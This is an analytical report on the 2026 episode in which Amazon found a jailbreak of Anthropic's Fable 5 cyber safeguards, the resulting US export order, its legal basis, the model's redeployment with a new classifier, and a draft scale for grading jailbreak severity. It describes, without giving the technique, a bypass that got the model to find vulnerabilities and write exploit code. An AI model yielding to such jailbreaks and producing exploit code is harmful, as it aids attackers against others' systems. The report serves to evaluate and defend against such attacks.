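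Anthropic had disclosed that *U* was high, saying repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. As with GPT-6 Astra, a jailbreak could show that the developer had underrated the model only if it revealed more skill than the developer had already declared. Amazon's finding was therefore evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also said it had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

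### From Amazon's finding to the order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the week. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic promptly about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

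On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and had taken both models offline by 10 pm. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

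The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. According to IAPP, Politico quoted an official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of requests. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security concern.

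It is also unclear whether this was a re-test. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed source says the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan could not establish whether that was why Amazon ran its tests. We Got This Covered, also relaying Politico, reports that a senior official claimed the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. The agency may have confirmed only that the jailbreak worked, which would not show how dangerous the results were.

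### What the government made public

The government sent its letter privately, and it became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were needed. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

Officials gave reasons elsewhere, not all of them about the jailbreak. Sacks wrote about a hole in Fable 5's guardrails. Another official made an argument about capability. Nolan reports that this official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked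 group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

The order's scope suggests that the jailbreak was not the only motive. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so a way past Fable 5's filters revealed nothing new about that model. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, while Anthropic was giving more organisations access to Mythos.

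On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether the capability was unique to this model and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress at a July hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, although CAISI did publish assessments of Chinese models in July.

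### Did the bypass reach anything specific to Fable 5?

Anthropic first responded on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then the company had tested other models on the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

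The company ran these tests itself and did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts. Both could have affected the results. For example, a fault is easier to find when the prompt points to the faulty piece of code than when the model has to search for it.

Outside specialists supported the conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter that more than 40 people had signed by 14 June. *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reports the letter's claim that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could do the same things. Axios gives no test scores to support this claim. Stamos told Axios that the worry was about "proofs of concept", which show that a flaw can be exploited and which defenders also use. He said that only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming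 otherwise. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had spoken with the technical staff involved.

Testers have to compare the models task by task. Suppose that other public models can between them solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and a jailbroken Fable 5 can solve 35. If all 35 are among the 40, the jailbreak has given an attacker nothing new. If 10 of them are not, the attacker has gained 10 tasks, even though 35 is less than 40.

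Anthropic made this comparison only for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It showed that those results were unremarkable, but the same jailbreak might have worked on harder tasks that Amazon never tried. The officials' argument about capability is strongest here, because someone who gets past Fable 5's filters might reach Mythos 5's skills, which an ordinary model lacks.

Testers could check this by trying the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and other public models cannot. If it failed on all of 50 such tasks, they could be about 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks was below 6% (3/50). Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it gave no scores from a test like this, and neither did the officials in their reported statements.

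Anthropic also called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which its filters are meant to block, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as "low-risk". A simple demonstration is not necessarily a usable attack, but by Anthropic's own categories, the filters seem to have missed something they were supposed to catch.

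The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, criticised Anthropic's position on different grounds. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards. The Center argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would justify government intervention in other industries. This argument depends on jailbreaks being easy and on their reaching most of what Mythos 5 can do, neither of which has been shown in public.

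Critics of the government doubted its motives as well as its evidence. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The administration had already barred Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's models for military work after a dispute over contract terms. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic", CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied that the order was related to the Pentagon dispute.

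### An export order needs no breach

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export regulation covers items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

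Both grounds concern the technology and who might obtain it. Neither requires the developer to have done anything wrong, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic had breached an assessment or mitigation duty. The European Commission can also demand stronger safeguards without proving a breach, but only after its own evaluation. In California, a case would have depended on what Anthropic had promised in its safety framework.

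Lawyers questioned whether the export rules applied. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

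Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. Fable 5's users see only its answers, but a rival could collect enough of them to train a competing model, a practice called distillation, so the government might argue that access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreign nationals within the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made a similar challenge in a lawsuit on 23 June.

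The choice of export law also affected what Anthropic had to do to make its models available again. A finding of weak safeguards would have identified what to repair. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and the four House members had to ask what criteria the department would use to lift the restrictions.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline. Mythos 5 remained limited to a group of American organisations at first.

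Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic describes one change, a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic mentions no new assessment of the model's capability, so the fix was one for weak safeguards.

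Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is only the company's account, but if it is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

The new classifier's value is hard to judge because Fable 5 now sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, an attacker has lost very little. The classifier matters more if the jailbreak could also have unlocked skills that Opus 4.8 lacks.

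In September Anthropic relaxed part of the restriction. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, users can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic still intends its safeguards to block the other risky uses. Some of the work that required a jailbreak in June is therefore now allowed.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that the testers can evaluate capability and attack the safeguards before release. If the testers use the same tasks for both, they will have *B* and *U* before any dispute begins.

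### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
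| **Breadth** | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | One technique that works on many |
| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | The model does most of the work |
| **Discoverability** | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | It is already public, or easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

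A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0, the lowest level. A jailbreak that is public, effortless and effective against many targets still gets that level if attackers could do the same things without it. Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of it. If the government was right that the bypass unlocked dangerous new capabilities, the level would be higher. The scale cannot resolve that disagreement without a measurement of the capability gain.

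Anthropic illustrates the axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output from a jailbroken model today would provide no gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The scale adds this comparison to a bypassed score. A regulator that knows only that *B* = 45 cannot tell whether an attacker could have solved the same 45 tasks with a free scanner.

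The scale does not measure whether the developer judged the model correctly. Suppose testers find equally serious jailbreaks in two equally capable models. One developer had declared the dangerous capability, while the other had reported that its model lacked it. Both jailbreaks get the same level, although only the second developer misjudged its model.

Even a jailbreak at CJS-0 can reveal a bad assessment. If a developer reported that its model cannot find a certain class of flaw, and the jailbroken model finds such flaws reliably, the report was wrong. The capability gain is still zero if three rival models can find them too. A regulator that closed the case because of the low level would miss the error, and the developer might use the same poor tests on its next model.

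Under Anthropic's moving baseline, a jailbreak of the first public model with a dangerous skill is serious. Once several companies have released models with the same skill, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, so its severity level falls, even though attackers may by then have more help than they had before the first release. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline is suited to deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards at all, while a moving one is better for deciding which current jailbreaks to fix first.
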